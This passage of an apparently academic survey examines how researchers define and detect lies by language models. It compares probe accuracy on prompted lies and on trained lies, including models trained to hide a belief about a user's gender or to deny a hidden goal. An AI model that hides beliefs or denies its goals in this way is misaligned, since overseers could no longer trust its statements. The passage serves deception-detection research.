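Most tests of lie detectors filter their questions in this way. Liars' Bench, a 2025 dataset by Kretschmar and colleagues, defines a lie as something the speaker believes to be false. But *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that it labels a reply to an instruction to deceive as a lie if the language model gives a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. Any reply labelled a lie under this rule is therefore both false and contrary to the model's belief, which excludes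 accidentally true lies.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count a statement as a lie only if it is false and the speaker believes it is false, as in the philosophers' objective view. In their first test, they take trivia questions that a language model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, then prompt the model either to be honest or to lie.

For their second test, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 language models to hide something. One set acts as if the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, these models use the feminine *allée*, but when asked directly, they respond that they have no information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only examples where the reasoning a model wrote before answering clearly showed the hidden belief.

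They measured each detector by its balanced accuracy, the average of the proportion of lies it catches and the proportion of honest answers it clears. Guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors did well on the prompted lies and much worse on the trained ones:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe of the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
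| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The perfect fact-checker in the last example would have a balanced accuracy of 0.90 on all 1,000 answers, because it catches 90% of the lies and clears 90% of the sincere answers. A lie detector can therefore score high by tracking whether an answer is true instead of whether the model believes it.

A fourth detector, a language model that reads the reasoning as well as the answer, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. Cooney and colleagues warn that the score is this high partly because they used the same reasoning to select the examples. Testing any detector raises a similar problem, because researchers need another way to verify that a language model believes the opposite of what it says, and that is already a kind of lie detection.

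von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, study language models that play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist who says that the 1969 moon landing was staged. The character is honestly mistaken, but the assistant that normally answers knows better. They count the statement as a lie because it contradicts the assistant's "default belief", and give a practical reason: the user receives the same false information either way. They also discard questions on which the default belief is wrong, so in their data too, every lie is false.

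They found that many existing probes detected something other than lies. In one test, the correct answer broke an instruction about which brackets to use, while a wrong answer followed it. All but one of the existing probes did worse than chance on this test, apparently because they scored obedient answers as more truthful. The remaining probe gave inverted scores elsewhere. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on examples where obeying instructions required a false answer. It separated true answers from false ones almost perfectly, even when the same character gave both.

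We might expect such a probe to follow belief, although its training labels follow truth. It has access only to the language model's activations, so it can't compare an answer with the world. The probe should therefore classify an honest mistake as true, unless the activations contain signs of doubt that the answer doesn't express. Researchers would have to test this on questions that the language model gets wrong.

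Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, come closest to the subjective lie. They aim to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that a language model believes to be false given the conversation so far, and they note explicitly that a knowing falsehood can be objectively true. They accept any of three kinds of evidence that it believes a statement:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the output of a search tool.
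- The language model makes the statement once researchers remove whatever gave it a reason to say the opposite.
- It could not have done well in training without learning the statement.

Suppose a traffic database wrongly lists a bridge as closed, and a language model reads the entry but tells a driver that the bridge is open. Under the first criterion, the model believes the statement is false, so it is lying even though the statement is true. The criteria can also conflict. If a tool reports that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the first criterion suggests that the model believes this, while the third suggests that it believes the tower is in Paris. Since any one criterion is enough, the model might count as believing both, and it would then be saying something it believes to be false whichever city it named.

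Hollinsworth and colleagues also studied trained lies by comparing two language models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, though one of them has it. The text of the denials looks identical, but a probe distinguished them almost perfectly. Even here the lie is false and the honest denial is true, so the result doesn't show whether the probe would detect a lie that happened to be true.

### Where language models depart from KD45

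The logic of subjective lies assumes that speakers have consistent beliefs, but *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that the probabilities language models give in separate conversations often break basic rules, such as the rule that a statement can't be more probable than something it implies. Stronger models are mostly coherent within a single conversation. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) also notes that larger models break the rules of logic and probability less often.

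Suppose a language model answers in one conversation that a bridge is open (p) and in another that it is closed (¬p). If we treat both answers as its beliefs, it satisfies B_mp and B_m¬p, so its statement "the bridge is open" is both truthful and a lie, and the six cases no longer exclude one another. MASK avoids this by assigning the model no belief, which treats inconsistency as ignorance.

Another solution is to treat each conversation as a separate agent. Smolin and Wilder had two language models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning, so one language model can hold different beliefs in different conversations. The choice of agent affects what counts as a lie. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the language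 model holds the opposite belief in the context where it makes the statement. They point out that Liars' Bench counts a statement as a lie if the model holds the opposite belief in any context.

Reasoning also makes dishonesty harder to tell from error in a language model. The model takes what it has already written as input for what it writes next, so its beliefs may change before it finishes a long answer. A liar in agent announcement logic, by contrast, keeps her own beliefs about the facts.

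KD45 also assumes perfect introspection, which language models lack. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that models sometimes claim knowledge they don't have or deny knowledge they do have. It also reports experiments in which models describe their own states correctly some of the time.

Researchers disagree about how much self-knowledge such experiments show. Some experiments test whether a language model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that could do so after special training, but also a study in which models' judgements about grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that models predict the randomness of their own output no better than that of other models' output.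 Another experiment changes a model's activations and tests whether the model notices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that the replies show only that the model registers something unusual, not that it monitors its own states.

These failures matter most for lies about beliefs. A KD45 speaker who falsely says she has no opinion must be lying, but a language model without introspection could be honestly mistaken. Cooney and colleagues found little sign of reliable introspection in Llama 3.3 70B, the model on which many earlier researchers built their test cases. If a version of it translated "I went" with the feminine *allée* but denied knowing the user's gender, the translation would be evidence that it believed the user was a woman, but would not show that the denial was a lie.
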